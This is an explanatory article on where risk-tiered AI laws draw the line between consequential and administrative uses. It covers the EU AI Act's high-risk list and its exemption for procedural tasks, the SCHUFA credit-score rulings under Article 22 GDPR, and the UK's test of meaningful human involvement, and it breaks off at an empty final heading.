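# Category boundary gaps in risk-tiered AI regulation

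## Risk tiers and the line between administrative and consequential uses

Legislators mostly regulate artificial intelligence by sorting its uses into risk tiers and giving every use in a tier the same duties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach worldwide. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It bans a handful of practices outright and places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A third tier of systems carries a few transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act leaves everything else almost unregulated.

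Much of the dispute about risk-tiered AI laws concerns the line between consequential and administrative uses. The laws regulate systems that make or shape consequential decisions more heavily than systems that only handle paperwork. A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, care, benefits or similar goods.

### What depends on the tier

The argument for tiers is that rules should be proportionate to risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets the Act as a balancing exercise. Lawmakers first weigh a system's possible harm to people's rights against the purpose it serves. They then weigh the remaining risk against the burden that rules would put on companies and regulators, and accept the risk where the burden is greater. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian,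 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance, which would be out of proportion for a spam filter. The balance looks different for a hiring tool. The European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a result, so they struggle to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly.

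The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. For example, a firm that sells scoring software is a provider, and a bank that runs the software is a deployer.

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, build in human oversight and write extensive technical documentation. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) locates the core requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act and contrasts them with the few obligations in the lower tiers. As *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) explains, deployers must inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them, and some deployers, chiefly public bodies, must also assess the system's impact on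 fundamental rights. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on a high-risk system's output, but no right to appeal them. Colorado's 2024 statute provides an appeal against adverse decisions.

None of this applies to a tool in the EU's lowest tier. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but the AI Act only encourages the tool's provider to follow voluntary codes. Gasiola and colleagues expect companies to seek the lower tier for that reason, and they use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever way of measuring risk gives the convenient answer. There is no track record yet, because lawmakers postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

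### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a mortgage. Software copies the figures from her payslips and bank statements into a form. Another tool summarizes her forty-page file in half a page. A model gives her a credit score, the bank's system places her in a queue ordered by score, and another tool recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the summary and the recommendation, then signs the refusal.

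Every earlier step could have changed the outcome, even though the officer formally made the decision. If the data-entry software drops a digit from the applicant's salary, every later tool uses the wrong figure. If the summary omits the letter explaining that she missed two payments while in hospital, the officer never learns this. If the bank has a cut-off, the score alone may decide the application. Her place in the queue matters if staff look closely only at the applications near the top. A busy officer may also find it easier to accept a recommendation, since disagreeing may take time and require a written reason.

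European lawmakers put credit scoring in the high-risk tier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this rule to cover systems that score individuals to determine their access to loans or housing, including when a credit agency produces the score and a separate lender uses it.

Many of the tools used alongside the credit score fall outside the credit category, though. The Commission excludes tools that help applicants complete the form, even if they show how particular answers affect the chance of approval. It also excludes tools that only value the house and tools that only set the price of the loan, even if the pricing tools rely on data from the credit assessment. Finally, it excludes tools whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if their output later feeds into the score. Each exclusion is defensible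 on its own, but a mistaken fraud flag can end an application just as a low score can.

### Three ways to draw the line

Legislators can draw the line by subject area, by the tool's weight in the decision, or by the degree of human involvement.

Subject area is the easiest of these to check. Annex III of the EU Act lists eight areas, among them education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, and names particular uses within each. The list is exhaustive, so a use missing from it stays out of this part of the high-risk tier until the Commission formally adds it. This makes the boundary clear but sometimes odd. The Commission considers credit assessment high-risk for a mortgage but not for a travel loan, and the list includes health and life insurance but not car insurance.

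A line drawn by weight depends on how much the tool's output affects the substance of the decision. The usual phrase is "material influence", and each law sets its own threshold. The EU Act combines this test with the list by exempting listed systems that do only minor procedural or preparatory work. Small differences in wording can change which tools a law covers. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed rules that would cover AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. The mortgage summary might count as a material influence, but it would almost certainly not count as controlling. The recommendation might not count as controlling either, because the officer could have rejected it.

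The third approach depends on what people do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts certain decisions that organisations base "solely" on automated processing. Under such a rule, the officer's signature can take the mortgage decision outside the rule if it reflects real human review, meaning that a person with the authority, time and information to decide otherwise examined the output. Regulators find this hard to verify from outside because the file looks the same whether the officer considered the output or signed by reflex. For the high-risk tier, the Commission's draft uses the system's intended purpose instead, and a provider cannot reach the lower tier "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement.

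A listed system that profiles people cannot use the EU's exemption and stays high-risk, however minor its task. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, health, economic situation or performance at work. Credit scoring is profiling, but copying a salary into a form is not, because it handles personal data without evaluating anyone. The Commission also accepts that grouping people by age, sex or height need not amount to profiling. Sometimes it is less obvious who is being profiled. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses a tool to spot inconsistent hiring decisions, and the tool loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

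### Two meanings of "administrative"

The word "administrative" can be confusing because it has two nearly opposite senses. In business, it means clerical. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, a summary of the draft guidelines, lists duplicate detection and support for "administrative workflow" among the functions that may fall outside the high-risk tier.

In public law, an administrative decision is an official ruling on somebody's rights or duties, such as a refused benefit or a withdrawn permit. *Netherlands* (2026), an article on automated decisions by Dutch authorities, uses the term in that sense, as does the Canadian government's directive on automated decision-making. But "administrative" can also mean clerical, so an "administrative AI system" could be a program that sorts an insurer's post or one that stops a family's income support. A reader who assumes the clerical meaning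 in a Canadian text will think the text exempts the decisions it mainly covers.

### Routes to the light side

A system that affects people can end up with light duties in several ways:

- A provider can describe the purpose differently, since EU classification depends on the intended purpose, the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.
- A company can add a human step between the output and the decision, which Yew and colleagues call a human "veneer".
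- A developer can split one system into modules that each look too minor to matter.
- The maker of a score can leave the final act to another organisation and maintain that it decided nothing.
- A company can say that its tool is not AI, or wrap the AI in ordinary rule-based software so that the claim sounds plausible.
- An organisation can use a general-purpose tool, such as a chatbot sold for no task in particular, for work that would make a specialised product high-risk.

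All of these can be done for innocent reasons. Banks want people to check scores, and engineers build software in modules because it is easier to maintain. Yew and colleagues focus instead on what they call "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its aim. They concede that documented cases under the AI Act are still few, and they rely on older examples from other fields. In one, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, then imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks and removed the rear seats afterwards.

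The Commission has tried to block several of these routes in its draft. Officials would assess a split system as a whole if the joint output materially influences a decision. A provider could not rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them, and a general-purpose product would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently ruling out such uses. A deployer that uses an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. All this is interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

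The claim that a tool is not AI looks harder to answer. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI give linear and logistic regression as examples of techniques outside it. Logistic regression is a standard way to build a credit scorecard, so two banks could refuse the same applicant on much the same grounds while only one of them runs a high-risk system.

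### Boundary gaps and boundary drift

A boundary gap exists when a system affects consequential decisions but the wording of a law, or the way people apply it, leaves the system in a lighter tier or outside the law. The mortgage summary may be an example. Boundary drift is change over time that leaves fewer influential systems under the heavy duties, and it takes three forms.

A system's role can change while its risk label stays the same. For example, staff who once checked its summaries against the file may stop doing so. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes a technical version of this, in which a model that looks low-risk in isolation produces high-risk outcomes once somebody connects it to a larger decision process.

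How providers classify their systems can change too. The same paper warns that companies may break up or rebrand high-risk systems to stay under a threshold without making them any less harmful. Providers may also become more willing to claim the lower tier as they see competitors do so unchallenged.

Legislators can also move the legal line itself, by shortening a list or by replacing "material" influence with "controlling". A postponement leaves the line where it was, but in the EU it has a lasting side effect, because most systems already on the market before the Act's cut-off date come under the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly.

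### What would count as evidence

To demonstrate a boundary gap, a researcher must establish both the system's legal tier and its actual effect on decisions. Registers, published audits and providers' classification files help establish the tier but contain little evidence of the effect. To measure the effect, a researcher could give loan officers identical files with and without the system's score, or plant wrong recommendations and count how many the officers catch. Records showing that staff nearly always agree with a tool are weaker evidence of its effect than they seem, because careful staff would also agree with a good tool. Showing drift requires such measurements on at least two dates. Showing deliberate avoidance also requires evidence of motive, such as an internal message or a sales brochure in which the provider advertises exactly what it denies in the technical file.

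Much of the available evidence consists of low counts, which are easy to read too much into. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these, around twenty, appeared in the public algorithm register. The auditors concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, which is consistent with deliberate avoidance.

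The same audit's findings are just as consistent with honest exclusion, since 167 of the systems were experimental and, according to DataGuidance's summary, organisations did not have to register every system. The findings are also consistent with plain non-compliance, because for more than half the systems the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. In slides on the audit, van Noordt (2024) quotes one body that had provisionally labelled its simpler systems "minimal" and expected to "have to reclassify some systems" once it did the actual classification, which sounds more like a backlog than a deliberate scheme. The small number of published hiring audits in New York City is hard to interpret for the same reason.

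A low number of declared systems could reflect honest exclusion, neglect or avoidance. Independent reviewers could distinguish these explanations by reclassifying a random sample of the undeclared systems. If the exclusions were honest, nearly all of the sample should stay in the light tier. If the cause were neglect, paperwork should be missing for harmless and influential systems alike. If it were avoidance, the sample should include a cluster of influential systems with carefully worded descriptions just below the threshold. The reviewers would not agree on every classification. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 exercise in which experts examined 106 AI uses against the EU's categories and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

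## The SCHUFA case and when a credit score counts as the decision

While the AI Act was still a draft, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to distinguish between preparing a decision and making one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and arose under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR had applied since 2018, but according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

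### Article 22 and the two-company problem

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains.

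A company may fully automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. People subject to such decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15.

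All of this depends on the word "solely", which had worried lawyers for years, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The word is especially hard to apply when two companies share the work. Suppose a credit agency's software computes a score with no human involvement, and a bank then refuses the loan in a letter signed by an employee. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* suggests that, on this reading, neither company may have made an automated decision, since the agency didn't refuse the loan and the bank involved a person.

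### What the Court decided

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the actual decisions.

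OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court doubted SCHUFA's account of its role and asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges held that a credit score can itself count as the decision, interpreting the term broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. They found that the decision was automated because SCHUFA's scoring is a form of profiling. To assess the effect on the applicant, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

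The bank's conduct therefore matters only to the last of these points. The Court treated producing the score as a decision, made before any file reached a loan officer, so the officer's signature could not make that decision any less automated. Human review at the bank can help SCHUFA only if it makes the score less decisive in practice.

The CJEU also gave a practical reason for rejecting the view that a score is only a "preparatory act". If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under Article 15. The bank might have to, but it would generally lack the information. The applicant would then have a right to an explanation but no way to get it, and companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the duties now fall on the credit agency as well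 as the lender.

This is a good argument for making agencies explain their scores, but a less obvious one for the ruling's other consequence, a ban on the scores unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is an awkward basis for a scoring business because people with poor records have little reason to give it. An agency also has no loan contract with the applicant, although it might argue that the bank's contract is enough. The remaining exception is authorisation by law. Germany had a provision on scoring in Section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was adequate because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

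The reasoning extends beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare the basis for decisions. A vendor that ranks job applicants for an employer could be in much the same position as SCHUFA if the employer rarely interviews anyone near the bottom of the ranking.

### How much reliance is enough

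The judgment sets no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a credit score before the score counts as the decision. The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the judges also wrote of a "determining role", which sounds more demanding. A refusal rate close to 100% for low scorers was enough in this case, but it is unclear whether 80% or 60% would be.

Whether a bank appears to rely heavily on a credit score can depend on which percentage is used. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a mortgage and 100 of them fall below its preferred score. The bank refuses 97 of those 100. It also refuses 300 of the other 900, because their incomes are too low or the house is worth less than the asking price. The score matches the outcome for 697 of the 1,000 applicants, and the bank could cite this 70% as evidence that it does not rely heavily on the score. But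 an applicant with a low score has a 97% chance of refusal. The 97% figure fits the Court's wording better, because the Court described what happens when a score is insufficient.

Neither figure proves that the bank relied on the score, though. The 97 may include people the bank would have refused anyway because its own records showed missed payments. To tell whether the score made the difference, a court would need to know how the bank treats similar applicants with different scores.

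Such evidence is hard for applicants to get. The bank has its refusal statistics and the agency has the scoring model, while the applicant usually has only a letter. The GDPR should help applicants, because it requires the organisation responsible for the data to demonstrate that it complies with the law's basic principles. However, the judgment does not settle who must prove strong reliance, because the Wiesbaden court had already found it as a fact.

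Oddly, an agency's duties also depend on what its customers do. The same score could be a prohibited decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and ordinary information when it goes to another. (The AI Act avoids this problem by classifying credit scoring by its intended purpose.) An agency therefore has a reason to collect assurances from lenders that they consider other things too. In its public response to the judgment, SCHUFA said most of its customers had told it that the score was important but not usually decisive on its own.

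The legal effect of adding a second factor should depend on how the lender uses it. If a bank rejects everyone with a low score and then checks the incomes of those who remain, the income check makes no difference to the people already rejected. If the bank combines score and income in a formula, a score with a weight of only 30% can still determine most refusals when nearly all applicants have similar incomes. If the formula produces the refusal without human involvement, the bank has made an automated decision of its own, however many factors it uses.

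The case is harder when a loan officer seriously weighs the score against an interview and payslips. The score then probably no longer plays a determining role, so the agency may fall outside Article 22. Yet the score may still be the reason some applicants were refused loans, and the bank cannot explain how the agency calculated it. This leaves a gap in legal protection much like the one the Court closed for scores that dominate a decision.

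### Token human involvement

A company that makes its own decisions cannot say that a separate lender made them, but it can say that an employee checked the software's output. In joint guidelines in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities advised that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

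Courts in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had investigated, and the district court accepted this in March 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It considered the team's role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. In the Ola case, the district court found that the company's system made deductions from drivers' earnings with no human involvement.

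The two Uber judgments differ mostly over evidence. The district court accepted a description of the review procedure, while the appeal judges wanted to know whether the reviewers could really have reached another conclusion. In effect, Uber lost because it could not provide that evidence about its own reviewers. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on Uber, since drivers cannot find out who in Kraków looked at their files, or for how long. Putting the same burden on a credit agency would be harder, because the agency may know little more than the applicant about how a bank's staff work. The Dutch rulings also do not bind courts in other countries.

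### What the agency must explain

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case. An Austrian court had already issued a final decision that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, according to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

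SCHUFA established that a score can be an automated decision, but as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, it did not determine how much an agency must disclose. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (CJEU, 2025), the judges required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted from the judgment by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. An agency might instead tell the person how much a change in her data would have affected the result, for example whether she would have passed with one fewer late payment.

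The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy, which SCHUFA had relied on against OQ. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that an agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court, which then balances the interests. Austria could not keep a rule that generally let trade secrets override the right of access.

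If CK's score was good, the refusal may have come from a mistake or an undisclosed threshold, and she could hardly challenge either without an explanation of what had happened. But the right to this explanation is certain only where there is an automated decision under Article 22, so an agency can still contest the request by arguing that the lender did not draw strongly on its score.

### Germany's scoring bill

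The German government responded to the SCHUFA ruling with a bill in February 2024. A new Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act would have authorised both the production and use of scores, but barred agencies from using certain data, including home addresses, names, social network activity and payments in and out of bank accounts.

The bill would have given agencies a clear legal basis and kept them from lowering applicants' scores for living in a poor neighbourhood. But some of the excluded data may help predict repayment. Bank account data in particular could help people who pay their bills reliably but have never borrowed. The bill also carried a legal risk, because the CJEU had warned that national laws authorising automated decisions must respect the GDPR's general conditions and cannot fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's.

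The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early in 2025. A 2023 EU consumer credit directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing. They do not have to show that the processing was decisive, which removes much of the argument about reliance. However, their claim is against the lender, which may still not know how the agency produced the score.

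### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new text would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

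The case for the clarification is reasonable. Under a strict interpretation, a bank that approves small loans online within seconds could never use the contract exception, because it could always employ clerks to do the work more slowly. Business groups have welcomed the change for this reason. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the Commission is abandoning a general ban and making automated decisions easier. The objection has some merit even though the proposed conditions resemble the present exceptions, because the necessity condition excludes very little if automation counts as necessary whenever a company chooses to automate a contract decision.

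The rewrite would leave the SCHUFA question largely unchanged, since courts would still have to decide when a score counts as a decision. It would mainly make it easier for companies that are already regulated to justify what they do.

Member states were unenthusiastic. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the change to Article 22 appeared to be gone from an early compromise text in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate. Further drafts followed before ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations on a final law cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members of the Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Swedish business federation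 Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks were on hold in December because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The existing Article 22 remains in force.

### The United Kingdom's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

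The Act also reverses the default, so companies may generally make significant automated decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

Supporters can argue that the boundary now better reflects how decisions are made. Signing a refusal letter clearly does not count as meaningful involvement, and the reference to profiling draws attention to cases where an officer sees little except a score. A lender also has less reason to stage a human review, because it can openly automate the decision and offer the safeguards. However, people must often object after the decision to get a human to look at their case, and many will not. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could move the boundary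 without a new Act of Parliament.

The new test concerns the quality of human involvement in a decision, but it does not settle whether a credit agency's score is itself a decision. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU delivered it after Brexit. A British agency could therefore still argue, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplies information and the lender decides.

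## The EU AI Act's exemption for procedural and preparatory systems

In the SCHUFA case, a low score nearly settled the outcome, but much of the software that organisations use around a decision does more routine work, such as copying, sorting, translating or summarizing. Under the AI Act, such software is high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, but Article 6(3), known as the filter, lets the provider take it out of that tier if its task is minor enough.

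The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 the most detailed material the Commission has published on this classification. The guidelines were due by 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission first planned to take comments until 23 June, then extended the period to 23 July, the date given on its summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

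The high-risk guidelines do not seem to have a final version yet. Mayer Brown (2026) still listed them as a draft at the end of July, though it reported that the Commission had adopted its final guidelines on transparency duties. *EU AI Regulation Decoded* gave the end of 2026 as the target for adopting the high-risk guidelines. Two later round-ups of EU news, Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, mention no final text. The May draft is therefore the best guide available, and it is too early to tell what the consultation will change.

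### The list in Annex III

The eight areas in Annex III are biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry covers recruiting people and managing them at work. The essential services entry covers public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, and emergency calls.

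A tool can fall just outside the Act's wording even if it matters a great deal to the person affected. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing, so the European Commission considers a tool that sets health insurance premiums high-risk. The Commission excludes a tool that checks whether a claim is valid or calculates how much to pay, though it acknowledges that the outcome might affect people's enjoyment of their insurance. A policyholder who needs an operation may care much more about the claim than the premium.

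Several entries apply only to systems that evaluate natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, so a tool that only assesses companies' credit is outside the list. The benefits entry applies to public authorities and contractors acting on their behalf, so a city cannot avoid it by outsourcing its claims department.

Human involvement makes no difference at this step. A tool that ranks CVs has the purpose of selecting candidates whether or not a recruiter reads the ranking. The provider must classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, when nobody knows yet how closely recruiters will follow its rankings.

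### The four conditions

A provider can use the filter if its system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

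The Commission treats this list of four conditions as exhaustive, so a provider cannot argue that its tool is harmless for any other reason. A tool that meets one of the conditions does not face a separate test of how dangerous it is. The Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain", but it wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers must also interpret the conditions in light of Article 6(3)'s general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

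Under Recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of decision-making, whether by people or machines. Taken literally, this would exclude almost every system from the exemption, because a bad translation or a scanner that misreads a date of birth can change the outcome of an application.

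The Commission nevertheless exempts translation tools, so it must be applying a narrower test. Its examples make most sense if the test is what a system contributes when it works properly. A good translation leaves an application's content unchanged, while even a good ranking changes which applicants get attention first. This test is workable but gives little weight to errors. Providers of exempt tools also avoid the Act's duties on accuracy and testing, which might have caught a bad translation.

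### Where sorting becomes judging

Software can sort documents and remain exempt if the categories are fixed and factual. In the Commission's examples, a school's system may file applications by the grade each pupil is applying for. A visa office's system may scan documents, convert them into searchable text, put them in folders such as "identity documents" and mark exact duplicates. If the system labels a document "less useful", hides it, ranks it by evaluating its content or comments on the applicant's credibility, it is no longer performing a narrow procedural task.

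The Commission would also exempt software that detects incomplete forms so that the office can return them. If the software fails to detect an attachment and the applicant misses a deadline as a result, the effect may be the same as a refusal, even though completeness sounds like a factual matter.

To qualify for the exemption, software that improves finished work must not change the conclusion. It can make a decision letter clearer, convert it into an accessible format or link each conclusion to evidence in the file. It must not propose a substantially different solution or change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. The Commission points out that legislators deliberately wrote "improve" instead of "review".

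Error-checking software is hard to classify under the exemption. Under the Commission's draft, software may flag errors and contradictions in finalized work. Suppose it flags that an official refused a benefit because the applicant earned too much, although the payslip in the file shows an income below the limit. If the official corrects the mistake, the applicant's legal position changes. A provider might argue that the official made the change and the software only prompted it, but the draft leaves unclear whether that is enough for the exemption to apply.

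The condition on decision patterns gives software a larger role, since a finished assessment may change after human review. Recital 53 gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's grading for anomalies. The tool may compare completed decisions with earlier ones, but it may not derive criteria from the earlier decisions to propose a new assessment. It should also explain any discrepancy to the reviewer, who must consider it together with the material behind the original assessment. This condition would not obviously cover the tool in the overlooked payslip example, because that tool compares a decision with the evidence, not with other decisions.

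Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking documents. They must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. According to the Commission, a preparatory task can provide general information but not a recommendation or evaluation of the particular case.

An assistant for benefits officials can be exempt if it supplies the law or the facts, but not if it applies the law to the facts. The Commission would probably exempt an assistant that finds the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. It exempts a chatbot that answers factual questions about the applicant, such as their age, but considers a chatbot high-risk if it answers legal questions about whether the applicant is entitled to care benefits.

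That distinction is clear in principle, but one chatbot could easily do all three jobs. An official might ask it what counts as income, then how much child maintenance the applicant receives, and then whether the maintenance counts. Only the last question requires an assessment of the case. A provider that wants the exemption would have to design and market the chatbot so that answering questions like the last one is not part of its purpose, although officials would probably most like to ask those.

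### Job descriptions, CVs and shortlists

A small change in a recruitment tool's function can change its tier. In one of the Commission's examples, a recruiter decides on the tasks, qualifications and skills for a job, and software turns them into a job description. The Commission would exempt this as a narrow procedural task. The software is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself from a brief outline of the job, or if it also compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates.

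The stricter treatment makes sense because if the software decides that a warehouse supervisor needs a degree, it excludes people before anyone has read an application, and those people never appear in the rejection statistics. The Commission also warns that a job description modelled on an employer's past hiring may apply old biases to new applicants.

Paragraph 253 of the draft applies similar reasoning to CVs. Software can qualify for the exemption if it converts file formats or puts degrees into standard categories without attaching any value to them. It is high-risk if it produces suitability scores, assesses how well a candidate matches the job or creates competence profiles that affect the shortlist. The Commission sees analysis and filtering as a continuum, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by saying that its product only "analyses" applications.

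Paragraph 254 sets a low threshold for what counts as evaluating candidates. A tool meets it by "appreciably" influencing the decision-making process, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. "Appreciably" sounds weaker than the "materially" of Article 6(3). Elsewhere the Commission refers to systems that "meaningfully" affect selection or play a "decisive role". A provider could reasonably ask whether these words describe one threshold or several, and the Commission should clarify this in the final guidelines.

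The remaining exemptions in recruitment are mostly uncontroversial. They include tools that schedule interviews, send acknowledgement emails or check a lawyer's bar membership against an official register. The membership tool reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem.

One of the Commission's exemptions is more doubtful. It covers a system that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission considers a sourcing tool high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and the tool returns a shortlist of matching people. But a recruiter can also get a list of matching people by searching the exempt database for "five years' experience". In both cases, a candidate is missing from the list if the software misread the dates on their CV.

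The best defence of the distinction is that the recruiter controls an exact search, while the sourcing tool determines which profiles match. That works for a simple database, but it is much less convincing if the search engine interprets the query, includes near matches and puts the most relevant CVs first, as buyers now expect. The provider could then describe what is in effect a ranking as a search function.

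### A benefits office with six tools

Suppose a city office handles applications for sickness benefit. A man applies in Ukrainian, and software translates his application. He talks to a case handler while another tool transcribes and summarizes the conversation. A third tool condenses his medical reports. The office also uses software to look for signs of fraud, order the queue and send each application to the right team.

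The Commission discusses all these functions in separate examples about public benefits. Applied to this office, they give the following result.

| Tool | Classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Listed but exempt | An unavoidable step that is not decisive for eligibility |
| Conversation summary | Listed but exempt | The case handler was present and can check it |
| Summary of medical reports | Listed but exempt | It only summarizes, and the case handler must review the relevant information |
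| Fraud flags | High-risk | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal |
| Queue ordered by assessed priority | High-risk | It influences the granting and timing of benefits |
| Allocation to a team | Not listed | It only recommends who should assess the application |

The fraud tool is high-risk even though a person takes over once it flags a case. The credit entry excludes fraud detection, so a bank and a benefits office could use much the same method to spot forged payslips and have their tools fall into different tiers. The difference makes some sense because losing sickness benefit can leave a person with no income.

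The category of the queue and the allocation tool could also depend on their design. The Commission's example of a high-risk system evaluates applications and prioritises them where resources are limited. A queue ordered only by date of arrival does not evaluate applications, so it would presumably stay out of the high-risk tier. Allocation software that sends housing claims to the housing team is harmless. The Commission considers such software high-risk if it assesses healthcare applications to decide which need an in-depth examination by an external body, even when a case handler makes the referral.

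The office's duties for each tool depend on how the tool is classified. For the fraud flags, the office would have to meet all the high-risk duties, including assessing the effects on fundamental rights. Uuk reports that the Commission is preparing a standard template for this assessment. For the exempt summary tools, the office would have none of the duties that the Act places on deployers of high-risk systems.

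### Classifying the office's tools together

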